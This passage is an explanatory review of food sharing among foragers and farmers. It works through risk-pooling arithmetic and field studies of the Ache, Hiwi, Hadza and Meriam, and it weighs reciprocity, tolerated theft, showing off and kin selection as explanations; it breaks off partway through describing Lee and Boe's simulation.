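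### Why a steadier share is worth more

If sharing leaves the amount of food unchanged, the benefit must come from who eats it and when. Suppose a hunter gets 16 units of meat one day in four and nothing on the other three, an average of 4 units a day. A simple way to represent diminishing returns is to value a day's food at the square root of the amount, so that 16 units are worth 4 points and 4 units are worth 2.

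Alone, he gets 4 points one day in four, an average of 1.0. If he shares equally with one partner whose luck is independent, there are three possibilities:

- Both succeed on 1 day in 16, and each eats 16 units, worth 4 points.
- Exactly one succeeds on 6 days in 16, and each eats 8 units, worth 2.83 points.
- Both fail on 9 days in 16, and neither gets any points.

The average is now 1.31 points. With eight sharers it is 1.84, and with a perfectly smooth supply it would be 2.0. The hunter eats an average of 4 units a day in every case. If the partners always succeeded and failed together, the average would stay at 1.0 points no matter how many partners there were.

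Winterhalder shows the same improvement unit by unit in a model of a successful hunter with 16 units of meat and a hungry companion with none. When the hunter hands over the first unit, he loses 0.13 points and his companion gains 1 point. Each further unit costs the hunter more and helps his companion less. Once both have 8 units, their combined points have risen from 4 to 5.66, and another transfer would not increase them. The calculation is the same whether the hunter gives freely, expects a return or gives in because defending the meat isn't worth the trouble.

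This gain from sharing depends on each extra unit of food being worth less than the last. Otherwise, a person with an irregular supply would do just as well in the long run as a person with a steady one. A lone hunter's luck averages out over a long enough period, but he and his family have to eat in the meantime. Winterhalder observes that a hunter who evened out his own catches over seven trips would get the same statistical benefit as seven hunters who pooled one trip each. But he would have to preserve the meat and refuse it to hungry neighbours.

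Sharing also makes a bad season that affects everyone somewhat less harmful. Suppose hunters succeed on 40% of days in a good season and 10% in a bad one. Average supply falls by three quarters, from 6.4 units a day to 1.6, whether or not people share. Lone hunters' points also fall by three quarters, from 1.6 to 0.4. In a pool large enough to smooth out all personal luck, points fall by only half, from 2.53 to 1.26, because the families whose hunters failed no longer bear the whole shortage.

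### When equal sharing makes things worse

Equal sharing can do harm when food is so scarce that returns no longer diminish. Suppose two families each need 10 sacks of grain to get through the year. If they harvest 16 and 6, equal sharing gives each 11 and both survive. If they harvest 12 and 6, equal sharing gives each 9 and neither survives, although the family with 12 would have survived by keeping its harvest.

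Winterhalder describes Michelle Hegmon's 1989 simulation of Hopi maize farmers in the American Southwest, in which rainfall, floods, hail and grasshoppers affected households' harvests. Without sharing, 46% of households survived for 20 years. When households pooled everything and divided it equally, 73% did. Survival was highest, at 92%, when each household met its own needs first and gave its neighbours only from what was left. Full pooling could leave households that had barely enough with too little, because they had to make up for neighbours who had lost nearly everything.

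Leaving the pool might then be sensible when conditions are very bad. Winterhalder and colleagues report that Kohler and Van West (1996) tested this idea on the farming villages of AD 901 to 1300 at Mesa Verde, in what is now Colorado. Larger communities formed when the reconstructed harvests favoured cooperation, and people abandoned the region when households would have done better by withdrawing from exchange. The timing fits the idea, but it can't show directly that families stopped sharing for this reason.

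Both examples come from farmers, whose harvest has to last for months. A foraging family that gets too little meat one day can usually make up for it on another, so a strict threshold is less likely to matter day to day. It matters more in a long shortage, when the whole camp has too little.

### Personal, camp and regional shocks

To see which shocks a pool removes, it helps to divide a person's risk by its source. Imagine a region with 1,000 camps of ten foragers each. Each forager's harvest has a variance of 100, made up of three independent parts:

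- 60 from personal luck, such as whether a hunter happens to meet an animal
- 30 from shocks that affect everyone in a camp but not other camps, such as a local storm
- 10 from shocks that affect the whole region, such as a widespread drought

The correlation between two campmates is (30 + 10) / 100 = 0.4, and between people in different camps it is 0.1. Averaging a kind of shock over *n* independent draws divides its variance by *n*. A camp of ten has ten draws of personal luck but only one of local weather, so sharing within the camp reduces the variance from personal luck from 60 to 6 and leaves the rest unchanged. If ten camps pool, they have 100 draws of personal luck and ten of local weather, but still only one draw of regional drought.

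| Who shares equally | Personal luck | Camp shocks | Regional shocks | Variance each person bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| Ten people in one camp | 6 | 30 | 10 | 46 |
| Ten people from ten different camps | 6 | 3 | 10 | 19 |
| All 100 people in ten camps | 0.6 | 3 | 10 | 13.6 |

Ten partners from ten camps are much better protected than ten from the same camp. They are also better protected than the members of a single camp of 100, each of whom would still bear a variance of 40.6, most of it from the camp's own shocks. Once a camp has enough hunters to smooth out personal luck, it gains far more from links with other camps than from growing.

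The variance of the average harvest across the whole region stays at about 10 in every row of the table, because sharing within the region doesn't change how much food it has. Sharing does make people's intakes move together more closely. Two people from different camps have a correlation of 0.1 if nobody shares. If each camp shares internally, the correlation rises to 10/46, or 0.22. If camps pool in groups of ten, the correlation between people in different pools rises to 10/13.6, or 0.74. Multiplying each correlation by the individual variance under the same arrangement gives 10.

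### Evidence from scattered farms

Records of farmers' scattered fields show the same difference between small local losses and widespread ones. In *Scattered land, scattered risks?*, Nyström (2018) tested McCloskey's theory using church tithe records from more than 1,700 farms in Scania, southern Sweden. Some farms consisted of dozens of strips spread around a village, while land reforms had consolidated others into single blocks. He counted a harvest as a severe failure if it was at least 30% below the farm's normal level.

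In years without a general disaster between 1810 and 1841, scattered farms had severe failures 2.8% of the time and consolidated farms 4.3%. In 1811, 1826 and 1837, when harvests were bad across the province, the rates were 46.8% for scattered farms and 36.8% for consolidated ones. Scattering strips within one village gave some protection against local bad luck but none against a drought or cold spring that affected the whole province.

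Overall, harvests varied about 18% more on consolidated farms than on scattered ones. If scattering were the only difference between the farms, the pooling formula would imply a correlation of roughly 0.7 between plots in the same village, high enough to make even 50 strips weak insurance. But the farms probably differed in other ways. Scattering doesn't protect against a shock that hits every plot, so both kinds of farm should have suffered about equally from such shocks, yet the consolidated farms did better in all three bad years. Nyström suggests that farmers with all their land close to home may have been able to manage it better.

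Scattering worked better in the Peruvian Andes, where Carol Goland studied 19 farming families. Winterhalder and colleagues describe one family whose eight potato fields yielded an average of 4,477 kg per hectare, well above the 3,100 kg it needed. The worst field yielded 958 kg per hectare and the best 11,818 kg, so a family that relied on a single location could have fallen far short. Goland calculated that seven fields would have been enough to make a shortfall very unlikely. The fields could protect the family because their yields differed so much in the same season.

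### Whether this is a conversion of aggregate into idiosyncratic risk

Ordinary sharing inside a camp turns some idiosyncratic risk into aggregate risk, which is the reverse of the "conversion of aggregate into idiosyncratic risk". If the ten campmates are the population, 60 of each person's 100 units of variance are idiosyncratic before they share and 40 are aggregate. Afterwards, everyone eats the same amount, so all 46 remaining units are aggregate for the camp. These are the original 40 aggregate units plus 6 of the 60 idiosyncratic units, which have become a risk that everyone in the camp bears together. The other 54 have disappeared from each person's intake.

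The phrase "conversion of aggregate into idiosyncratic risk" is more accurate for a wider pool. People in one camp can't protect themselves from a local storm by sharing among themselves. If they pool with nine other camps, the storm becomes one of ten independent draws, and its contribution to their variance falls from 30 to 3. The storm was already idiosyncratic at the regional level, and the wider pool lets people in one camp benefit from that. A regional drought affects all ten camps equally, so spreading that risk would require partners outside the region.

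People can also change the correlation between their harvests by changing how they forage. Suppose the ten campmates search in different places or specialise in different foods, so that 80 of each person's 100 units of variance come from personal luck, 10 from camp shocks and 10 from regional ones. Each person's own harvest is as risky as before, but the correlation between campmates falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and the variance each bears after sharing falls from 46 to 28. This does turn some aggregate risk into idiosyncratic risk. Winterhalder cites a possible example among the Kubo of Papua New Guinea, who shared food throughout the community while individual hunters specialised in particular places and kinds of prey. Sharing makes such specialisation safer, because a person who looks for only one kind of animal would otherwise go hungry whenever he failed to find it.

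For natural selection, the effect of pooling depends on where the members of a type live. If a type is spread across all 1,000 camps, its average food supply has a variance of about 10 whether or not its members share, and sharing helps it mainly because food has diminishing returns. If all its members live in one camp, sharing among themselves leaves this variance at 46, but pooling with nine other camps reduces it to 13.6. A wider pool therefore reduces a risk that all members of a local type face together.

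## Sharing within the camp: how much risk it removes and why people do it

The arithmetic of pooling assumes that campmates share everything they catch. Some foragers nearly do this with meat while they are on the move, but people in larger settlements share with only a few other families.

### How much of their food people get from others

For *Food Sharing among Ache Hunter-Gatherers of Eastern Paraguay* (1984), Kaplan, Hill and colleagues went on nine foraging trips with Ache bands of 15 to 28 people. Over 81 days, they recorded who had obtained the food on about 5,500 occasions when someone ate. In three quarters of the cases, it was someone other than the eater or the eater's spouse, parent, child or sibling. For meat, the figure was 89% when the eater was a man, 86% when the eater was a woman and 84% when the eater was a child.

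Ache hunters ate less of the meat from their own kills than other people did. If the meat had been distributed at random, the men would have eaten from their own kills about 108 times in the sample, but they did so only 50 times. Their wives and children got no more of the meat than expected by chance. People shared gathered food less completely, and favoured themselves and their close family.

The bands included nearly ten men on average. If ten men had independent luck and shared equally, the standard deviation of each man's meat supply would be 32% of a lone hunter's. But Ache hunters tend to fail on the same days. If good and bad days follow a bell curve, McElreath and Koster's estimates imply a correlation of roughly 0.16 between two average hunters' chances of bringing back any game. If ten such hunters pooled equal-sized catches, the standard deviation would fall only to about 49%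 of a lone hunter's, though this would still remove about three quarters of the variance. All ten would fail on about one day in 40, compared with one in 1,000 if their luck were independent.

In *Food Sharing among Ache Foragers*, Kaplan and Hill (1985) estimated that sharing improved nutritional status by 20% for honey, 40% for meat and 80% for all foods together. Such estimates depend on how quickly the value of extra food falls as a person gets more. Suppose a hunter gets 2 units of meat every other day, and the value of a day's meat is its square root. Without sharing he averages 0.71 points a day, while a steady 1 unit a day would give him 1 point, or 41% more. This is close to the 40% for meat, but it is an illustration, not Kaplan and Hill's method. If value rises with the 0.6 power of the amount, the gain is 32%, and with the 0.3 power it is 62%.

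These percentages measure the assumed value of food, which may not translate directly into survival or births. In *To give and to give not*, a review of sharing in 45 societies, Gurven (2004) noted that nobody had measured how food transfers affect human survival and fertility. Sharing clearly makes the food supply steadier, but it is much less certain how many more children people raise as a result.

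Sharing reaches fewer families in permanent settlements. A second paper by Gurven, *Reciprocal altruism and food sharing decisions among Hiwi and Ache hunter–gatherers* (2004), analysed records from a Hiwi village of 37 families and an Ache reservation of 23 households. The Hiwi still got about 95% of their diet from wild food, while the Ache on the reservation lived mostly on crops. In the recorded Hiwi distributions, people gave away 846 of 1,190 kg, or 71%. But each distribution reached an average of only 2.6 of the 36 other families among the Hiwi and 1.9 of the 22 among the Ache.

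A family that always shared equally with two or three others would get two thirds to three quarters of the maximum risk reduction from pooling. The families who received food could change from one distribution to the next, which would widen the pool somewhat. A Hiwi village of 106 people therefore consists of much smaller, overlapping pools rather than a single one.

### Whether people share risky foods or just large ones

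If people share food to protect themselves against bad luck, they should share the least reliable foods most widely. Both the Hiwi and the Ache do this. Gurven and Kim Hill ranked each food by how much its harvest varied and how rarely different foragers obtained it at the same time. People gave away a larger fraction of the riskier foods, even among packages of the same size. Each extra kilogram in a package also raised the share given to other families by about one percentage point.

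The effects of risk and package size on sharing are hard to separate because risky foods often come in large packages. Among the Hiwi, riskier foods went to more families only because they came in larger packages, whereas among the Ache, risk had an independent effect.

The Meriam fish and collect shellfish in many different ways, so their harvests make a better test. *Risk and reciprocity in Meriam food sharing* (Bliege Bird et al., 2002) compared how often each method failed with how often people shared at least some of a successful harvest.

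| Method | Trips that fail | Average harvest (kcal) | Successful harvests shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netting sardines | 0% | 2,547 | 5% |
| Collecting shellfish on the reef flat | 0% | 1,962 | 36% |
| Spearfishing | 50% | 414 | 30% |
| Fishing from the beach with a small hook | 25% | 709 | 30% |
| Fishing from the beach with a large hook | 51% | 735 | 64% |
| Trolling from a boat | 54% | 3,076 | 85% |
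| Hunting turtles at sea | 33% | 23,908 | 100% |

Spearfishing fails half the time, but people share its catch slightly less often than shellfish, which collectors always find. This is probably because a speared catch is usually too small to divide. When Bliege Bird and colleagues left out turtles and considered harvest size and failure rate together, both helped to predict sharing, but size was about twice as strongly correlated with it.

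Among the beach methods, however, people were more likely to share catches from the riskier ones. After allowing for the size of the harvest and the sex of the forager, the odds of sharing a catch were 15 times higher for small-hook fishing and 38 times higher for large-hook fishing than for sardine netting. Insurance might explain this pattern, but so might admiration for people who catch difficult fish.

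Societies with other ways to cope with food shortages also seem to share less. In *The evolution of daily food sharing*, Ringen, Duda and Jaeggi (2019) compared non-industrial societies around the world and found that daily sharing was less likely where people stored food, kept animals or traded with outsiders. This fits the idea that sharing protects people from shortages. However, stored food and livestock are also easier to keep from hungry neighbours than a fresh carcass, so the comparison doesn't show that people share in order to protect themselves.

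### Three explanations

Reciprocity is giving that depends on having received, or expecting to receive, from the same partner. A lucky hunter feeds an unlucky one today because he expects the other man to feed him later. Sharing of this kind is a form of insurance in which past gifts serve as the premium.

Tolerated theft means giving up food because it isn't worth defending. A man who has already eaten his fill gains little from another kilogram of meat, while a hungry neighbour may be willing to fight for it. The neighbour may get a share just by asking persistently, without using force, and he owes nothing afterwards.

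Kristen Hawkes suggested a third explanation in *Showing off* (1991), that men may gain more by feeding many people, who then treat them favourably, than by feeding only their families. In later versions, a difficult kill is an honest signal of a hunter's quality because a poor hunter can't fake it. People who notice the signal may prefer him as a mate, ally or neighbour for their own reasons, without having to give him anything in return for the meat.

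Reciprocity can be worthwhile even when partners return very little. Gurven modeled a hunter who gives away part of his catch and later receives some food in return. Suppose a hunter has 100 units of meat and the value of food eaten in a day is the square root of the amount, so eating everything himself is worth 10 points. If he keeps 25 units, worth 5 points, and gives 15 units to each of five families, he breaks even when each family returns just 1 unit, or 7% of its share, on a different day. If all five returned food on the same day, each would have to return 5 units, or a third of its share, for him to break even.

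This is why Gurven argues that very unequal exchanges don't disprove reciprocity. But whether sharing benefits a selfish hunter also depends on what he would receive if he kept everything. If the five families would have given him the same food anyway, he lost 5 points by sharing and gained nothing. Gurven's model treats the rate of return as fixed and doesn't account for how it would change if the hunter became stingy. Insurance can explain why people give only if harvests fail at different times, givers receive more than they otherwise would, and people who refuse to give lose some of their protection.

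### Whether harvests fail at different times

Fishing and hunting luck usually differ enough between households for sharing to help. Over 56 sample days, Bliege Bird and colleagues asked four Meriam households at a time what they had caught. On average, 47% of the households obtained some seafood on a given day, so often some had food and others didn't. The correlation between Ache hunters' luck is 0.16, which is also low enough for pooling to work well.

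People also share food that nearly everyone has. Gurven describes Hiwi women giving roots to women who already have roots, so nobody ends up with more than before. The Mbuti of central Africa do the same with honey. These exchanges don't reduce anybody's risk that day. They may help people maintain relationships that will matter in an emergency, or people may have more than they can use and lose little by giving it away.

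### Whether givers receive more

Researchers usually test for reciprocity by checking whether families give more to the families that give more to them. Gurven collected or calculated this correlation for eight groups. In the table, 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Group | All food | Meat |
|---|---|---|
| Hiwi (Venezuela) | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Ache on forest treks | 0.26 | −0.16 |
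| Ache in the settlement | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Yanomamo (Amazonia), four samples | 0.16 to 0.50 | – |
| Pilaga (Argentina) | 0.42 | – |
| Aka (central Africa) | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Hadza | – | 0.46 |
| Meriam | 0.14 | 0.01 (turtle only) |
| Dolgan and Nganasan (Siberia) | 0.65 | – |

Most of the correlations are positive, but many are weak. Gurven estimates that a family that gives another family 1% of its food can expect about a third of 1% of that family's food in return. He concludes that giving depends on receiving to some extent, more than tolerated theft would predict. He concedes that no theory is precise enough to predict how strong the correlation should be if reciprocity is the cause.

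Positive correlations can arise even if nobody keeps accounts. If people simply give bigger pieces to their neighbours than to families on the far side of the camp, neighbours will exchange a lot with each other and distant families little, which produces a positive correlation across pairs. Gurven checked for this among the Hiwi and the settled Ache by controlling for how closely families were related and how far apart they lived. For all foods, measured as percentages of production, the Hiwi correlation barely changed, from 0.23 to 0.21, while the Ache correlation fell from 0.37 to 0.25. (These figures differ slightly from those in the table because he analysed the data differently.) Kinship and distance therefore explain some of the pattern, but not all of it.

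The Hadza are the most disputed case. In their work on nuclear families, Hawkes, O'Connell and Blurton Jones found that neither a man's hunting success nor the time he spent hunting affected how much meat his family received from other men's kills. In *Hadza meat sharing* (2001), they concluded that Hadza sharing does not fit the insurance explanation.

Gurven got his correlation of 0.46 from the same three anthropologists' records. Both findings can be true, because Hawkes and colleagues looked at the total meat a family received from everyone, while Gurven looked at how evenly each pair of families exchanged it. Families that live close together can exchange more with each other even if a poor hunter's family eats as well as a good hunter's. The total matters more to a man deciding whether to hunt. If it stays the same when he hunts less, he can't be hunting to earn other men's meat.

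The Meriam evidence is also unfavourable to reciprocity. Bliege Bird and colleagues recorded nearly every turtle that people on the island of Mer took in a year, 121 in all, and traced 1,199 transfers of meat to other households and feasts. Outside feasts, turtle meat passed between 118 pairs of households, and in 106 of those pairs it went only one way. They also followed eight households' exchanges of all kinds of seafood for 15 weeks, and in 18 of 22 pairs the giving went only one way. Households that gave away more did not receive more in total.

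Gurven replies that turtles may be a special case. If the Meriam give yams, bananas or chickens in return for turtle, a study of turtle meat shows only part of the exchange. Bliege Bird and colleagues had considered this. Garden food had become a very small part of the diet by then, and turtle supplied about half of all the calories that people foraged during the year, so they had little else to give in return for such large gifts. Bliege Bird and colleagues acknowledge that eight households over 15 weeks are a small sample. Returning a gift may also take longer than a year, but they warn that the idea of reciprocity becomes untestable if its defenders can always ask for more time.

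The Meriam may need insurance less than most foragers do. Every household had money from government payments and could buy food, and seafood provided an average of only 630 kcal per person a day. A family whose fishing failed would not have gone hungry. The results show that people can keep sharing widely without repayment, but not how Meriam families would treat each other if they couldn't buy food.

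Repayment may also come mainly in emergencies. Gurven reports that Ache who gave away a high proportion of their food were more likely to receive help when illness or injury kept them from working. This is some of the best evidence for the insurance explanation because it links past generosity to help when people needed it most. With this kind of insurance, it would make sense for a good hunter to give away more food than he receives day to day, just as many people pay for home insurance all their lives and never make a large claim. A study of a few weeks of ordinary meals would detect little of it.

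### Whether people who don't give lose their share

Field reports describe both harsh punishment and remarkable tolerance of people who contribute too little. Gurven retells an account from the Gunwinggu of northern Australia in which two family groups thought a third was not producing enough and gave it less food. The third group began to produce and share more, and the others resumed normal relations. Other societies have mocked stingy people or driven them out of camp. In one old report, a group of Ache men killed a hunter who was growing fat on game while his wife lost weight.

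But among the Batek of Malaysia, some healthy adults regularly took more than they contributed. When an anthropologist asked why nobody expelled one of them, people answered, "because he is a Batek". The wives of two such men worked harder to make up for their husbands' laziness. The Chácobo of Bolivia also supported several unproductive households for years.

Anecdotes like these can't show how often people punish free-riders, because a single expulsion is more memorable than years of tolerance. The Meriam study is more useful because it covers ordinary exchanges. Households that gave away a smaller proportion of their harvest received no less from others. Among the eight households, the five that never shared turtle received an average of 298 kcal of fish a day from other people, while the three that did share received 57. This sample is too small to prove that households benefit from sharing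 less, but it contains no evidence that doing so harms them.

People may also judge each other by effort instead of results. Gurven points out that on Ache treks, the number of hours a man hunts has no effect on his daily catch after controlling for ability, so an empty-handed hunter may have worked as hard as a successful one. Punishing him for bad luck would be unfair and poor insurance. If campmates feed everyone who makes a reasonable effort, the amounts that pairs of families exchange may show no reciprocity, as with meat on the forest treks, even though a man who stayed in camp all week without an excuse might soon go hungry.

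The idea fits the report that visitors to an Aka camp must help with the work if they stay for long, and the Ache and Hadza practice of feeding pregnant women who work less. But it needs a test of its own, such as whether people who hunt fewer hours for no good reason receive less meat. Among the Hadza, hunting time made no difference to a family's share, which counts against the idea.

### How much people give because others demand it

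There is plenty of evidence that people who obtain food have a real say in who gets it, which they would not have if tolerated theft were the whole explanation. Gurven notes that a typical Hiwi family made up about 3% of its village and an Ache family about 5% of its settlement, yet both kept 20% or more of what they acquired and gave the rest to fewer than six other families. The Dobe !Kung often ate tortoises and small antelope within the family, even when others in camp might have been hungry.

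Foragers can also avoid demands by eating before they return. Gurven mentions several Lengua men in Paraguay who stuffed themselves with ostrich eggs and brought only a few back to camp, to avoid feeding people who produced too little. Berbesque and colleagues found that Hadza men eat much of what they get before returning to camp. Yet foragers carry a great deal of food home, knowing that others will expect a share. They must either want to share it or find it worthwhile to put up with the demands.

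Gurven also argues that need alone does not drive sharing, because if it did, people would share more when food is scarce. Reports on the Ik of Uganda, the Ojibwa and the Northern Shoshone describe them sharing less at such times. Before the harvest, the Batak of the Philippines share with fewer households, and those households live on average about half as far away as the ones they share with at other times.

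This is weaker evidence against tolerated theft than it may seem. In a shortage, the person with food is probably hungry too, so he has more reason to defend it. Tolerated theft depends on the difference between the holder's need and his neighbour's, and that difference can narrow when everybody has too little. Whatever the cause, the Batak's pools shrink in the season when the whole community is short of food.

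*The "I" in egalitarianism*, a recent experiment with the Hadza by Smith, Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues in *PNAS Nexus*, shows how much taking can contribute to equality. According to *Self-interest, not spontaneous generosity, drives equality among Hadza hunter-gatherers* (Dolan 2026), 117 adults each divided 12 tokens with an unnamed person from their own camp. Each token was worth a dried banana chip. A coin flip decided whether the player started with eight tokens and the campmate with four, or the reverse. Players could then give tokens, take them or do nothing.

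Of those who started with more, 41% gave some away, but 30% took more. Of those who started with less, 59% took tokens. Washington State University's *Study tests notions of sharing among hunter-gatherers* adds that the most common choice was to take everything, which players did more than 21% of the time. The final division was close to the equality of real Hadza sharing only when people who started with less took from those with more.

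Stibbard-Hawkes argues that Hadza camps share food very equally, and he rejects the conclusion that Hadza equality is a myth. But he says people often have to press for their share, with a good deal of complaining and friction. Earlier experiments seldom let players take anything, so they left out an important part of how people share in camp.

The experiment supports the idea that demands matter, but it isn't a direct test of tolerated theft. The campmate couldn't object, resist or repay the player later, and nobody else could see what the player had done. A hunter who brings a zebra back to camp faces all of these pressures. The players' behaviour shows what many Hadza would like to do in private, which may be quite different from what they can get away with in camp.

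Reciprocity can develop when people have time to form relationships. In *Risk and the evolution of human exchange*, Kaplan, Schniter, Smith and Wilson (2012) had volunteers forage in a virtual world. They could forage in a place where returns were high but unreliable or one where they were low but steady, and they could give each other food. Nobody had to repay a gift. People who foraged in the steady place hardly shared, while sharing among those in the unreliable place increased greatly over time. Laboratory volunteers may behave differently from foragers who have known each other all their lives, but the experiment shows that unpredictable harvests can lead people to start sharing without threats or an established custom.

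These explanations can apply together, even to a single gift. In *Food Transfers Among Hiwi Foragers of Venezuela*, Gurven, Hill and colleagues (2000) give the example of a person who hands over food both because he hopes for something in return and because he expects a beating if he refuses. Kaplan and Hill had also found that Ache sharing of meat and honey fitted the predictions of both tolerated theft and reciprocity, although better foragers gave more than they got back.

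### What good hunters gain

If good hunters don't receive more meat in return, they may benefit in other ways. Hawkes and colleagues first thought that women might favour good hunters as lovers in exchange for meat. But they later saw that a Hadza hunter can't direct extra meat to a lover any more than to his wife, so a woman gets as much of his kill whether or not she favours him. They now think that men compete for status and that a successful hunter becomes a more desirable neighbour.

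Good hunters' families do not obviously eat better than others. Hawkes and colleagues found that the children of better Hadza hunters were better nourished, but attributed this to their mothers, who were more successful at finding food. Stibbard-Hawkes, Attenborough and colleagues (2020) measured body fat and haemoglobin, which reflects how much red meat a person eats, and compared them with men's reputations as hunters. They found no nutritional advantage in being a well-regarded Hadza hunter or in marrying one.

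Some evidence points to other rewards. Gurven reports that successful Meriam hunters have more sexual partners and more children for their age than poor hunters, and that the children of good Ache hunters are more likely to survive. But these are correlations, and a strong, healthy man might be both a better hunter and a more attractive husband whether or not he gave away meat.

Showing off also can't explain why women share. Hiwi and Ache women share packages of a given size as widely as men do, and they often deliberately collect more palm fibre or roots than their families can eat. They have little to gain from more mates, so Gurven suggests that they are showing their willingness to cooperate. The Meriam men and women were also equally likely to share harvests of the same size and risk. Competition for mates might help explain why men choose to hunt big game, but people's reasons for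 sharing must be broader.

Researchers have argued for decades about why men hunt. When Gurven and Hill defended the view that men hunt mainly for their families, Hawkes and her co-authors replied that Gurven and Hill had misunderstood the Ache and Hadza data. In *More Lessons from the Hadza about Men's Work* (2014), Hawkes, O'Connell and Blurton Jones answered a newer study that also favoured family provisioning. They described big game as a collective good, which everyone in camp enjoys whoever provides it. In *Targeting the Hunting Hypothesis* (2025), they argued that Hadza evidence contradicts the idea that early men hunted big game to feed their own mates and children.

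### How the motive affects protection and production

Gurven points out that reciprocity, tolerated theft, showing off and favouring kin can all make people's food supply steadier. The amount of risk a camp removes by sharing is therefore weak evidence of why its members share. But their motives do affect who can rely on the shared food and how much reason people have to contribute to it.

Explanations for sharing differ in who gets fed when one hunter has a week of bad luck, another breaks his leg, a third has never been good at hunting and a fourth is lazy. If people share only with those who give food in return, the unlucky hunter will soon repay what he received, but the other three may lose their partners. If people reward effort, they will also feed the unskilled hunter, and probably the injured one, but not the lazy one. Under tolerated theft, all four can eat if they are in camp and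 can press their claims, which may be hard for someone who is injured or has little influence. If hunters share to show off, they will feed everyone whose good opinion they want, but only when they have killed something impressive.

Reciprocity is therefore best suited to short-term bad luck, which is the idiosyncratic risk in the pooling formula. Sharing according to need can also cover lasting differences in ability or family size. For example, Ache and Hiwi families with more people to feed receive more food. None of these motives helps when the whole camp has no food to share.

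The motive also affects how much food there is to share. In a camp of eight families that divide everything equally, a man who brings home an extra kilogram adds only 125 g to his own family's supply. If he expects his neighbours to share with him in return, giving away the other 875 g may still benefit him. Under pure tolerated theft he gets nothing in return for it, and he might do better to wait for others to bring food. Gurven and colleagues describe a model in which producers and scroungers can coexist. Scroungers are more common in it when the group is larger or when the producer eats less before others arrive. Sharing could then make each person's food supply steadier but smaller on average.

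Hadza hunting shows how much a family's meat supply may depend on the producer's share. At the Hadza kill rate, a hunter's family would get about 1 kg a day if it received the hunter's 30 kg share of every kill, and about 0.5 kg if it received only the 13.5 kg that other families got. Both figures are overestimates, since most kills were smaller. A man who hunted only small animals would bring home much less than 1 kg a day, though he might be able to keep all of it.

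If a Hadza hunter's family usually gets a larger share than others, big game may feed it at least as well as small game would, even after the meat is shared. If it gets only an ordinary share, the advantage is doubtful. Hawkes and colleagues say that a successful hunter's household sometimes received more than others but usually did not. A man who hunts big game may therefore be providing for his family, seeking status or both, and his neighbours' meat supply depends on his continuing to find big game worth hunting.

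## Kin networks, and who counts as the bearer of a risk

Foragers usually favour relatives when they share food, but how much they do so depends on how they live. Gurven, Hill and Kaplan (2002), in *From Forest to Reservation*, compared Ache sharing on forest treks in the early 1980s with sharing in a permanent settlement in 1998. On average, a household in the settlement gave about 3% of its food to each of the others. It gave about three percentage points more to a household that included close kin (a parent, child or sibling) than to an unrelated one, after controlling for distance, need and what the other household gave back.

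On the treks, kinship made no clear difference to how much food one family gave another once the distance between campfires was taken into account. A family gave six or seven percentage points less of its food to a family at another fire than to one at its own, and relatives tended to sleep at the same fire. Relatedness is roughly the chance that two people share a copy of a gene through recent common descent, which is 0.5 for full siblings and 0.125 for first cousins. The pairs of families most likely to share a fire had an average relatedness of 0.25, compared with 0.08 for other pairs.

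In *Food Sharing at Meals*, Ziker and Schnegg (2005) found that kinship was the strongest predictor of sharing between households in a mainly Dolgan community in northern Russia. But close relatives are too few to account for most sharing in a forager camp. *The Relative Importance of “Cooperative Context” and Kinship in Structuring Cooperative Behavior* cites a comparison of 32 forager societies in which primary kin, such as parents and siblings, generally made up less than 10% of a band, or fewer than three people in a camp of 30.

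Studies that compare people two at a time may also overstate the importance of kinship. Simpson (2022), in *Social Support and Network Formation in a Small-Scale Horticulturalist Population*, analysed who regularly helped whom among all 108 adults in a Nicaraguan farming village. Relatedness and repayment mattered much less than how the whole network was arranged, such as whether two people already had a helper in common. The data cover goods and labour as well as food, and come from a single year.

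### Helping kin and being repaid by kin

Kin selection can favour helping relatives because they share the helper's genes. A gene for helping can spread if the relative's benefit, multiplied by relatedness, exceeds the helper's loss. Full brothers have a relatedness of one half, so a man who loses 1 unit of fitness by giving his brother meat still gains genetically if his brother gains more than 2. Because food has diminishing returns, a hungry brother gains more from the meat than a well-fed one, so kin selection predicts that people will favour the relatives who most need food.

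Reciprocity could also produce a preference for kin. Relatives often live close together and trust each other, which makes them good partners for exchange. If reciprocity explains the preference, people should favour the relatives who have given them the most.

Sharing on the Ache reservation fits reciprocity better than kin selection. Households that produced little relative to their needs received more food, whether or not they were related to the giver. Among their relatives, people favoured those who had given more in the past over those who would have benefited more.

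Gurven, Hill and Kaplan found that repayment there was stronger between relatives. For each extra unit of food that one household got from another, beyond what chance would predict, it gave back about 0.45 units if the two were close kin and 0.22 if they were not. For garden crops, the figures were 0.63 and 0.13. On the treks, repayment for all foods together was close to zero among close kin and 0.34 among other families, although the sample included only about 20 pairs of close kin.

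Repayment between relatives may depend on their staying together. *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation* reports significant reciprocity in three of six camps. Those three had more stable membership, and kinship effects also appeared stronger in them. But they were also larger, and six camps are too few to separate the effect of stability from that of size.

None of this rules out kin selection, since a gift to a brother who repays it still helps spread the genes they share. The two explanations differ most for relatives who can't repay, of whom children are the largest group.

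### Children and the death of a parent

In *The emergence of humans*, Kaplan and Robson (2002) argued that large brains and long lives evolved together. In *The Evolution of Human Life Expectancy and Intelligence in Hunter-Gatherer Economies*, Robson and Kaplan (2003) proposed that resource flows between generations should replace fertility as the key demographic consideration.

*Sociality, Food Sharing, and the Evolution of Life Histories* (Lee and Boe 2024) averages records of food production and consumption for the !Kung and three Amazonian peoples, including the Ache. In these averages, people do not produce as much as they eat until about age 20. Their production peaks at about 50, and they still produce a surplus at 65. Raising one child to 20 takes about ten years of an average person's food.

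A parent's death can waste everything already invested in a child because, as Lee and Boe point out, raising a child halfway to independence does not produce half a surviving child. If an adult has a 1.5% chance of dying each year (an invented figure), a child has a 26% chance of losing its mother before age 20. If two other adults would each raise the child in her place, and deaths are independent, the chance of losing all three is only 1.8%. A kin group can therefore insure a child against its mother's death.

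Food sharing also helps couples through the predictable years when they have many children to feed. In a calculation that Lee and Boe describe, a couple who had a child every two years had twice as many mouths to feed per worker after 14 years of marriage. Families at other stages of life, and older people with few dependants, can help support them.

Lee and Boe simulated how widely people should share to get these benefits. Their simulated people were all of one sex and inherited their risk of dying at each age, with occasional mutations. They compared three arrangements:

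- A household consisted of all the living descendants of its oldest woman and shared with nobody else.
- A kin group included relatives as distant as third cousins and shared all its food internally.
- Several kin groups, mostly unrelated, formed a group of 8 to 25 people. Each kept half its food and put the other half in a common pool.

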